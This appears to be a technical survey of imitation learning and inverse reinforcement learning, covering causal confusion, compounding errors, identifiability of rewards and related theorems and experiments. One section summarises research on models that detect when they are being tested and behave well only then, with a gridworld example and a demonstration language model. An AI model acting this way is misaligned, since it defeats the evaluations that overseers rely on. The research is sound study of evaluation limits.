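In all of these examples, the expert saw the factor that was hidden from the imitator. Some influences on recorded actions are hidden from the expert too. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with airline tickets. The airline's pricing experts know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which the records leave out. Operating costs also push the final prices up or down, but the experts don't know these costs when they set their margins. An imitator should try to infer the demand but not copy the effect of the costs.

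Ordinary cloning mixes the two. Let h_t be the history up to time t, and let π_h(h_t) be the best prediction of the expert's intended action from that history. The recorded action a_t is the intended action plus noise, so a clone learns

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[noise | h_t]

The last term can be nonzero. Costs that persist for a few steps have already affected recent prices, so recent history helps predict those costs.

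Since Shao and colleagues assume that noise from k steps ago is unrelated to the present noise, averaging over all cases with the same older history h_{t−k} removes it:

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate plausible continuations from the older history, then fits a policy that satisfies this equation. They tested it on 40 recorded episodes of 500 steps each. In the ticket simulation it came closest to the expert, while cloning, with or without history, earned little more than a random policy. DML-IL also did best in three simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed. Its advantage shrank as k grew, and at k = 20 in the ticket simulation it did about as well as a method that removes the noise but does not infer the demand.

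Their bound on the loss shows what more data can and can't fix. Over T steps, the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the training error, ν grows as older history becomes less informative, c reflects how the noise disturbs behaviour, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history leaves uncertain. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not δ. The target policy also treats past actions as the expert's, so delusions can still occur.

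Shao and colleagues use these assumptions to avoid the impossibility theorem of Ruan and colleagues. They acknowledge that the assumptions often fail in healthcare, where noise doesn't simply add to the intended action, and that data generally can't confirm the value of k.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) considers a hidden factor that the expert knows and the imitator sees only through unreliable measurements. For example, a driver senses how slippery the road is, but the recordings contain only rough indications such as wheel slip. If the sensors change between the recordings and deployment, a clone that relies on them can choose the wrong actions.

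Leaving the measurements out doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 30% of roads are slippery, but 80% of the slow cars in the recordings are on slippery roads, because their drivers had already braked. A clone given only the car's speed learns that slow cars usually keep braking. Bo and Ghassami instead ask what the expert would most often do if someone set the car to that speed on a randomly chosen road, which has a 30% chance of being slippery. In this example, the expert would usually stop braking.

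Their target doesn't depend on the sensors, although it can change if slippery roads become more common. They give conditions under which a learner can recover it from demonstrations by combining several imperfect measurements, and they report that, on partly simulated patient data, it withstood shifts better than cloning. The target minimises how often the imitator disagrees with the expert, regardless of how serious each disagreement is. In this example, it would be wrong on the 30% of roads that are slippery, where a mistake may do the most harm.

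### Longer and more complex tasks

Early causal methods worked only on short tasks with few variables. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested them on simulated robots navigating mazes. A four-legged "ant" had up to 1,000 steps and a humanoid up to 2,000. The imitators couldn't see the ant's orientation or the velocity of the humanoid's centre of mass. They received readings from a compass disturbed by wind or a vibration sensor disturbed by tremors, and the pattern of wind or tremors changed at deployment.

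The causal version of each method uses the diagram to decide which recorded variables the policy may rely on, and it leaves out the disturbed sensor. Checking every variable at every step would be impractical in such long tasks, so Tagor and colleagues analyse a window of a few steps and apply the result throughout. This is valid if hidden influences are short-lived and the same causal structure holds at every step.

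They also replaced cloning and GAIL with two newer algorithms. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the imitator's own, then applies reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn learns a value function whose implied rewards would explain the expert's behaviour. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
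|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best non-causal method | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Choosing the right variables made the largest difference in the ant mazes, where every non-causal method failed completely. The choice of algorithm mattered more as the tasks got harder. Causal cloning accumulated small errors, and causal GAIL learned little about the later parts of a long maze because it rarely reached them. The better methods can't be ranked on the large humanoid maze, because even the expert seldom solved it and the differences between methods are within the margin of error.

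These imitators succeeded without recovering what the expert saw. The ant's orientation stayed hidden, so the strict condition for matching the expert was not met, but position, joint angles and velocities were enough to navigate by. The gains came from ignoring a misleading sensor, the compass. The learner needed the causal diagram in advance to know which sensor to ignore. It could not have learned this from its training scores, because policies that used the compass did about as well under the original wind as those that ignored it.

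## Policies that agree wherever the expert went and differ elsewhere

Demonstrations can fail to determine the right policy even when they record everything the expert saw, because they only show what the expert did in the situations that came up. A policy also needs an action for every other situation.

Suppose a robot learns from an expert to walk along a mountain ledge with two lanes, an inner one beside the rock and an outer one at the edge of a cliff. The expert is careful and always stays in the inner lane, so every recorded step is a step forward in that lane. Two policies can fit these records perfectly and still differ in the outer lane, where one steps back towards the rock and the other steps over the cliff.

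The two policies have the same occupancy and the same value because neither reaches the edge. Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues holds only if we treat such policies as the same, which is harmless if the copy is flawless. But suppose the robot strays to the edge on 1% of its steps in the inner lane. Over 100 steps, it never falls if its policy is to step back, but has a 63% chance of falling under the other policy (1 − 0.99^99).

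More records from the same expert would not help, because a careful expert never strays to the edge and so never shows how to recover. An expert who strayed there once in every 1,000 steps and stepped back each time would be a better teacher, because 10,000 steps would include about ten examples of recovery.

When the context is hidden, the wrong policy can fail from the first step even if the robot executes it perfectly. In the ledge example, nothing goes wrong until the robot makes a mistake, so the danger depends on how often it makes mistakes and what happens after them.

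### How small errors add up

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term "covariate shift" for an imitator's drift into states that the expert rarely or never visited. The usual bound for cloning, which grows with the square of the number of steps, comes from assuming the worst after the first error. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps in the expert's own states, and each wrong step costs 1. The chance that the first error happens at step t is at most ε, and every step from then on could be wrong. Over T steps, the expected cost is therefore at most

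ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which people usually round up to T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the sum is 50.5, or about half of all steps.

The bound is much lower if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and the imitator has an error rate of ε in the states that it reaches itself. Its expected cost is then at most uTε. On the ledge, if u is two steps, this bound is 2 instead of 50.5. But an imitator can't learn to achieve a low error rate at the edge from the records of a careful expert.

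### When more input makes imitation worse

An imitator can also learn the wrong rule for situations that do occur in the records. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and an identical network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

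Training can favour a network that relies on the light over one that looks for pedestrians. Suppose that in 1,000 video frames the driver brakes once, for 30 frames. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on only two frames, so it is 99.8% accurate. A network that looked for pedestrians and judged 99% of frames correctly would score worse. But when the network that relies on the light is driving, the light is off, so it never starts to brake.

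De Haan and colleagues call this failure "causal misidentification", because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. They tested for it in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a car has to climb out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot hops), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the imitator's input included the expert's previous action, which in the games was a number printed on the screen. The other version left out the previous action or replaced it with random noise.

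All the imitators reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When the imitators didn't receive the previous action as an input, their rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Imitators that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

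De Haan and colleagues cite as further evidence a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues that had a similar outcome. The imitators drove in a simulation based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and some also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
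| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The extra input improved prediction but cut the distance driven by almost half. The difference in collisions is less certain because the results varied so much.

Statistical tests on the records may not reveal which inputs the expert used. In MountainCar, the two variables that influenced the expert shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. A standard test measures how much information each variable adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. None of the three added more than 0.027 bits, so the result would wrongly suggest that the expert used none of them. The test fails because the previous state and action completely determine the current state, so the current variables add no information.

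De Haan and colleagues therefore let the imitator experiment. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and compared the total rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of episodes, but it needs a reward signal, which imitation learners usually lack. They also tried asking the expert instead. GAIL, which trains on its own behaviour, did about as well on Hopper with the extra input as without it, but needed about 1,500 episodes.

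Other methods avoid the need for rewards:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the case where the previous action is the misleading input. Knowing this in advance lets the method work from recordings alone.
- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use control over the system's starting state to find inputs to mask. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influences the expert.
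- Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, combine demonstrations from several environments and look for features that relate to the expert's actions in the same way in all of them.

The approach of Bica and colleagues requires the misleading inputs to behave differently across environments. It could learn to ignore scenery if the demonstrations came from several cities, but it would have no basis for ignoring the brake light if the light worked the same way in every car.

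### Is the problem causal?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal diagnosis. A confounder in the usual sense is an unrecorded variable that influences both the state and the action, but the data in de Haan and colleagues' experiments include the previous state and action. Spencer and colleagues point out that cloning would then learn the right policy from unlimited data if the data covered every situation and the network could represent the expert's policy. They agree that an unrecorded variable, as in the previous section, would cause failure even with unlimited data.

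They attribute the failures to feedback between the imitator's actions and its later inputs. For example, a car learns that braking in one frame is almost always followed by braking in the next. Once it brakes by mistake, that braking leads it to brake again. A small error rate does more damage when the errors concentrate on inputs that the imitator affects.

Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the benchmark tests with stronger optimisation and different types of model. They gave the imitator 25 demonstrations and averaged the results over seven random seeds.

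| | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,514.6 ± 111.4 | 4,388.4 ± 494.8 | 4,338.1 ± 791.7 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |
| Ant | 4,185.9 ± 1,081.1 | 3,352.9 ± 1,800.9 | 2,919.2 ± 1,967.9 |

On MountainCar, the extra input no longer did harm. On the walking robots Walker2d and Ant, average scores were still 17% and 13% lower with the extra input, although the spread is wide. These results support the view that better training can remove much of the problem on simple benchmarks. They don't cover the Atari games or the driving simulation.

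The two groups disagree mainly about what would fix the problem. In the brake-light records, the first frame of each braking episode is evidence against the wrong rule, because the driver is braking while the light is still off. With enough such frames and a capable network, cloning would learn to ignore the light, as Spencer and colleagues argue. But their argument assumes that the data cover every situation. A careful expert's data do not, so the ledge records contain no comparable frame.

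Spencer and colleagues make this distinction by dividing problems into three regimes. In the table, C is the largest ratio, across all states, of the imitator's visit frequency to the expert's.

| Regime | Can the imitator represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state? | Bound on the loss from cloning | What can reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | approaches zero | more data |
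| "Goldilocks" | no | at least occasionally | the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | T²ε | asking the expert |

A family of algorithms called ALICE is designed for the middle regime. The simplest version runs the imitator in a simulator to see which states it visits, then gives more weight to the expert's records from those states. If the expert spent 0.1% of steps at the edge of the ledge and the imitator spends 2% there, each recorded step at the edge gets a weight of 20. This reduces the loss to the order of Tε if the estimated weights are accurate. It cannot help if the expert was careful and never went to the edge, because there are no records from there to weight.

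### Two systems that produce the same records

On the ledge, an imitator could guess that stepping over a cliff is dangerous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed a case where any sensible guess can be wrong, using two physical systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations from both are identical, but each expert's policy makes errors grow exponentially in the other system.

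The state is two numbers, y and z, and the action is two numbers, u and v, which are added to the state. The construction has a parameter μ, which is 0.4 in the table.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.4y + 0.6z + u | −0.9y + 0.6z + u |
| Next z | −0.6y + 0.2z + v | 0.2z + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4y − 0.6z | 0.9y − 0.6z |
| Expert's v | 0.6y | 0 |
| Next y with this expert | 0 | 0 |
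| Next z with this expert | 0.2z | 0.2z |

Suppose every demonstration starts with y = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6z and v = 0, which keeps y at zero while z shrinks by 80% per step. No number of these demonstrations is enough to tell which system produced them or what either expert would do if y were not zero.

That matters as soon as y drifts slightly. Expert 1 multiplies y by −2.3 at each step in system 2, and expert 2 multiplies it by 2.3 in system 1. If an imitator copies the wrong expert, a deviation of one millionth grows to about 17 after 20 steps.

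No linear policy that matches the records can prevent the deviation from growing in both systems. Any such policy has the form u = ay − 0.6z, where the imitator has to choose a without evidence. (It also has to choose how v depends on y, but this doesn't affect the growth of y.) At each step, the deviation is multiplied by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. These factors always differ by 2.3, so at least one has a size of 1.15 or more. Even the best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in both systems.

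Doing nothing would be safe. The table shows how large a deviation is after 20 steps, as a multiple of its original size, if z starts at zero.

| Policy | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | about 17 million |
| Expert 2 | about 17 million | 0 |
| Best compromise that matches the records | 16 | 16 |
| Do nothing (u = v = 0) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

System 1 corrects itself through z. A positive y pushes z down, and a negative z then pulls y back towards zero. The expert's action −0.6z cancels this pull, which does no harm because the expert also controls y directly. An imitator that copies the visible part of this policy removes the natural correction without learning what should replace it.

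Doing nothing also has a drawback, because it fails to imitate the expert. If an episode starts at z = 1, the expert keeps y at zero, while an imitator that does nothing lets y rise to 0.6 at the next step. The imitator must therefore accept either a definite error in ordinary episodes or the risk of exponential growth after a small deviation.

### From the example to a theorem

With these linear policies alone, an imitator could copy the expert exactly from a few demonstrations, and y would never leave zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore added a second region of the state space, where half of the episodes begin. There the expert applies a complicated function that cancels another function in the dynamics and brings the state to exactly zero in one step. The imitator can learn this function only approximately from n demonstrations, so its step leaves a small error in y. It then continues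 in one of the two systems with a deviation that no demonstration showed.

Their main theorem concerns a family of such problems. The size of the learning error is ε_n = n^(−s/k), where s describes the smoothness of the unknown function and k its number of inputs. Some algorithm achieves an error of this order in the expert's own states. But for every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, there is a problem in the family where the expected loss at deployment is at least a constant times

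min{1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

Here H is the number of steps, and L and M limit how steeply and how abruptly the imitator's policy can change. If s = k, the learning error falls in proportion to 1/n, so the imitator would need about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep 1.05^H ε_n at the same level in a task 100 steps longer.

The result applies to any way of using the records, including inverse reinforcement learning and methods that know the true cost function. It relies on three main assumptions:

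- The imitator doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise in the environment. If it knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable. In the example, one step without any action from y = 0.1 and z = 0 would be enough to identify the system, because y would move to 0.14 in system 1 and to −0.09 in system 2.
- The policy is smooth and has no memory. Any randomness is the same in every state, like a fixed amount of noise added to each action.
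- The demonstrations leave out the direction in which errors grow.

Each system is stable both on its own and when its expert controls it, so the effect of a disturbance shrinks at least exponentially. The instability comes from combining a stable system with an imperfect imitator.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for systems that are unstable without control. The loss is at least a constant times min{2^H ε_n, 1} for every policy, including random policies and those with memory. The proof requires H ≤ ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state dimensions, so it covers a 100-step task only if the state has at least 43 dimensions.

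These are worst-case results about systems designed to be difficult, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice. In simulations of the stable construction, ordinary cloning behaved as the theorem predicts. Its error in the critical direction grew over the episode, and further training worsened its performance even as its prediction error on the expert's states fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system's stability kept their errors from accumulating.

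### Ways out

Imitators can avoid the lower bound for stable systems by giving up one of the restrictions on their policies. A one-dimensional example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows how. Suppose the next x is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, and the imitator doesn't know which. Any smooth, deterministic policy without memory behaves roughly like u = kx near zero, and so makes errors grow by at least 20% per step in one of the two cases. Four other strategies work better:

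- **Alternating.** The imitator chooses u = −1.2x at one step and u = 1.2x at the next. One of these brings x to exactly zero, and the other can at most multiply it by 2.4 beforehand.
- **Remembering.** After one step, the imitator can work out the sign from what happened and choose the right action from then on.
- **Randomising.** The imitator tosses a coin between the same two actions at each step. After ten steps, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that x is not zero, but in that case it is about 6,300 times its original size.
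- **Switching by distance.** The imitator chooses between the two actions according to the size of x, with the choice changing more and more rapidly close to zero. This policy is deterministic and has no memory, but it isn't smooth.

Two popular techniques in robotics have some of these properties. A diffusion policy generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so the randomness of its actions can differ from state to state. Action chunking means choosing several actions at once and executing them without checking the state in between. In the simulations, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Simchowitz and colleagues saw no exponential growth in error with chunking. They attribute this to the system's own stability, which can reduce errors during each chunk.

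People usually justify such techniques on the grounds that human experts solve the same task in different ways, but in these simulations the techniques helped even though the expert was deterministic and smooth. The authors call their evidence preliminary, and it comes from a system that is stable without active control. Chunking could be riskier in an unstable system.

Better demonstrations can also prevent exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning avoids it if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction, for example because of noise in the expert's movements. The bound on the loss then contains a factor that grows only in proportion to H. The proof assumes that the expert keeps the system stable and that both policies are smooth, but the system may be unstable on its own.

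In the two-system example, a single demonstration from y = 0.1 and z = 0 would distinguish the two experts, because expert 1 would choose u = −0.14 there and expert 2 would choose u = 0.09. An expert who strays a little therefore gives the imitator information that a perfect expert's demonstrations lack.

### Why discrete actions are easier

The exponential bound may seem to contradict the T²ε bound, and especially Foster and colleagues' result that the loss need only grow linearly with task length. Doubling the length quadruples T² but squares 1.05^H.

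The bounds differ in what they count as an error. The milder ones use the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's at all. With discrete actions, such as moves in a board game or words in a text, an imitator can often match the expert exactly. With continuous actions, it almost never does. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but the probability that its answer is wrong by some amount is still 100%, so ε = 1 and the T²ε bound is useless.

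Rounding the actions to a finite list would make exact agreement possible again. But each rounded action would differ slightly from the one the expert intended, and those differences can themselves grow exponentially.

### Tests of language models

People who test a language model before release must similarly use a finite record of its behaviour to infer how it will behave in other situations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses whether such tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in all situations, not just the tested ones.

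The analysis describes a conversation as a history h of inputs and responses. A model's policy π_θ(a|h, z) gives the probability of each response a. It depends on the model's underlying alignment θ and possibly on a signal z that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tests cover only a finite set of histories.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on z.
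3. At least two possible policies agree on every tested history but differ on others.

It concludes that no test based on those histories can tell the two policies apart. The proof is short. If the signal takes separate values, the probability of a tested history with inputs o_1, …, o_t and responses a_1, …, a_t is

Σ_z P(z|test) Π_i P(o_i|h_{i−1}) π_θ(a_i|h_{i−1}, o_i, z)

The tester chooses inputs by the same rule for both policies, and the responses are assumed to follow the same rule too. Every tested history is therefore equally likely under both policies, so repeating the same tests can't reveal a difference.

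The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already supposes that the two policies behave identically under test. The conclusion would hold even if neither policy used the signal z. The signal matters because it can make wider testing less effective. Testing another history rules out every policy that fails there if policies don't use z, but a model that does use it could respond well to a question during a test and differently to the same question in ordinary use.

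Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid in which an agent has to avoid lava. Guardrails were always present beside the lava during testing, but only half of the time at deployment. One policy always took the safe route, while another took it only when there were many guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Each policy ran for 100,000 episodes under both conditions.

| Share of episodes that failed | During testing | At deployment |
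|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe route | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the safe route only with many guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The better the signal distinguishes testing from deployment, the more a model's behaviour can change between them. If the model can tell the two apart only through the signal, and they are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any given response can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the signal carries about which one is taking place. For example, if I is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the difference is at most 20 percentage points. Making tests resemble ordinary use therefore limits this kind of switching, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves well in either condition.

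Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result. It wouldn't apply if the possible policies were so restricted that any two that agreed on all the tests also agreed everywhere else. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless, that benchmarks are invalid or that a model that passes them is deceptive. Tests can still find failures and measure performance in the situations they cover.

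One objection is that training may favour simple policies over those that switch between two kinds of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro replies with a small language model, built as a demonstration, that switches in this way. It shows that such policies are possible, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

Two models can give the same answers through different internal computations. A tester who could observe those computations might notice that one model checks for signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro recommends collecting this kind of internal evidence, but does not claim that current methods for interpreting it are reliable enough to guarantee alignment.

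## Behaviour that fits opposite goals

A caregiver who always braces a trembling arm may want patients to be comfortable. The same behaviour would fit a caregiver who wants patients to be in pain and always picks the wrong way to cause it. So even a learner that knows the expert's policy in every situation may not know the goal behind it.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the goal behind behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function can help predict behaviour under new conditions, where a copy of past behaviour may not. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour gives little evidence of what drivers would do under a lower tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes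 how economists inferred what Danish car owners want and then calculated what those owners would do under tax rates that the country had never tried.

### Ambiguity about a rational expert

Suppose the learner knows that the expert is optimal and that the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0

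P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)^(−1) R lists the discounted reward that the policy collects from each state. The condition means that the expert could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Many rewards satisfy it, including zero reward everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, never changes which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states have the same optimal policies as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

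Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it must value y too.

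An experimenter who could design environments freely would need only a few to work out an agent's rewards. Choices between pairs of states, arranged like a knockout tournament, identify the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which it switches reveal that state's reward, and a single environment can test all the remaining states at once. With 100 states, 14 environments are enough to find the best and worst, and ten more determine every other reward to within a thousandth of the range between them.

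An experimenter who can only move walls learns more slowly, but using one maze is still much worse than using several. Amin and Singh simulated 10 × 10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even in the best estimate from a single maze, the largest error for any square averaged more than 5.

### A planner and a reward

All of this assumes that the expert is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and find an ambiguity that more environments need not remove. Their argument has four steps:

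1. Behaviour comes from a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into a policy, so π = p(R). The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes.
2. An observer can learn the policy, at best in every situation, but sees neither the planner nor the reward.
3. For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that leads from one to the other. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.
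4. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward.

Step 3 relies on a planner that pays no attention to goals, but the problem doesn't depend on such planners. For any planner p, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p finds the best policy for a reward, −p finds the worst. Two minus signs cancel, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and the pair (−p, −R) always produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

In the caregiver example, suppose bracing makes a patient comfortable and pulling causes pain. A caregiver who values comfort has a reward of 1 for bracing and −1 for pulling, and these signs are reversed for one who values pain.

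| Goal | Reward for bracing | Reward for pulling | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | −1 | picks the best action | brace |
| Pain | −1 | 1 | picks the worst action | brace |
| Comfort | 1 | −1 | picks the worst action | pull |
| Pain | −1 | 1 | picks the best action | pull |

Seeing the caregiver brace rules out the last two rows but not the first two. Watching the caregiver with other patients doesn't distinguish the first two either. If bracing hurts the next patient and pulling doesn't, the caregivers in both rows will pull. New mazes did help Amin and Singh, because every explanation they considered had the same rational planner.

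No real caregiver is perfectly anti-rational, but people make systematic mistakes, and an observer has to distinguish these from their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The payments could mean that the digits changed how much people wanted the wine and chocolate on offer, or that the digits distorted people's judgement of what they wanted.

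### How costly a wrong goal can be

The regret of a policy is the difference between the highest value attainable under a reward and the value that the policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = max V_R − V_R(π)

Suppose that the learner can't rule out either R or −R. Reversing the reward changes the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy under −R is the worst under R. Adding the two regrets gives

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = max V_R − min V_R

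The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have under R. Whatever the learner does, at least one of the two terms on the left must be half of that or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

In the caregiving example, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot that always braces has no regret if the goal is comfort and a regret of 2 if it is pain. Tossing a coin guarantees an average regret of 1, and no policy has a better guarantee.

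### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out unhelpful ones, even though a competent caregiver who values comfort seems simpler than an incompetent sadist. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and identify three unhelpful explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be. In the table, R_π is the reward that gives 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other. The same construction made every policy in the ambiguity set optimal.

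| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | zero everywhere | wants nothing |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | R_π | wants to do exactly what it does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | wants to do anything else |

Applying the planner to the reward produces π, so any pair that explains the behaviour already contains a program for π. A few more instructions turn that program into any of the three pairs. If the shortest explanation takes K bits, each of the three pairs takes at most K + c bits, where c is the length of the extra instructions. By the same reasoning, (−p, −R) is at most c bits longer than (p, R).

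A sensible explanation probably needs many more bits. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and, for instance, why anchoring seems to affect the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and one person's may change. Armstrong and Mindermann give these reasons for the claim, but they state it as a conjecture.

The argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and all other pairs take extremely long programs. Switching languages changes the length of a program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is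 a gap in the proof, but it offers little help to a learner, because choosing a language that favours the sensible pair requires already knowing which pair is sensible.

Explanations of similar length can also have very different probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of only 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. For opposite goals, symmetry is the better argument. A program that searches for the worst action is about as long as one that searches for the best, so there is no reason to expect the true goal to belong to the shorter pair of program and goal.

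Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the three explanations can also run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not mixtures that use different ones in different situations.

### What assumptions about the expert can supply

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even a weak assumption can help a lot. In the caregiving example, it is enough to assume that caregivers choose the better action more often than not.

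Most methods assume more than this. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA). Here A measures how good the action is compared with the best one, and β measures how consistently the agent chooses well. If a caregiver braces 90% of the time and β = 1, the model implies that bracing is better than not bracing by ln 9, or about 2.2.

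A good fit doesn't show that the model is correct. A caregiver who picked the worse action 90% of the time could leave the same records, and the model would fit them perfectly while mistaking the worse action for the better one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that, in a closely related model, any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be explained by some reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own if the model of behaviour is wrong.

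*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how wrong the common models can be before the inferred goal becomes unreliable. The Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β if the learner only has to rank policies. Assuming β = 2 instead of 1 would halve the inferred advantage of bracing, but bracing would still rank higher. If the learner only needs an optimal policy, the expert can follow any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. The model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error.

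Skalse and Abate prove that, with the standard models, even a tiny mistake about the environment or about how the agent discounts the future can also lead to a reward very different from the true one. Their results describe worst cases, but they also cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors and more accurate models reduced them.

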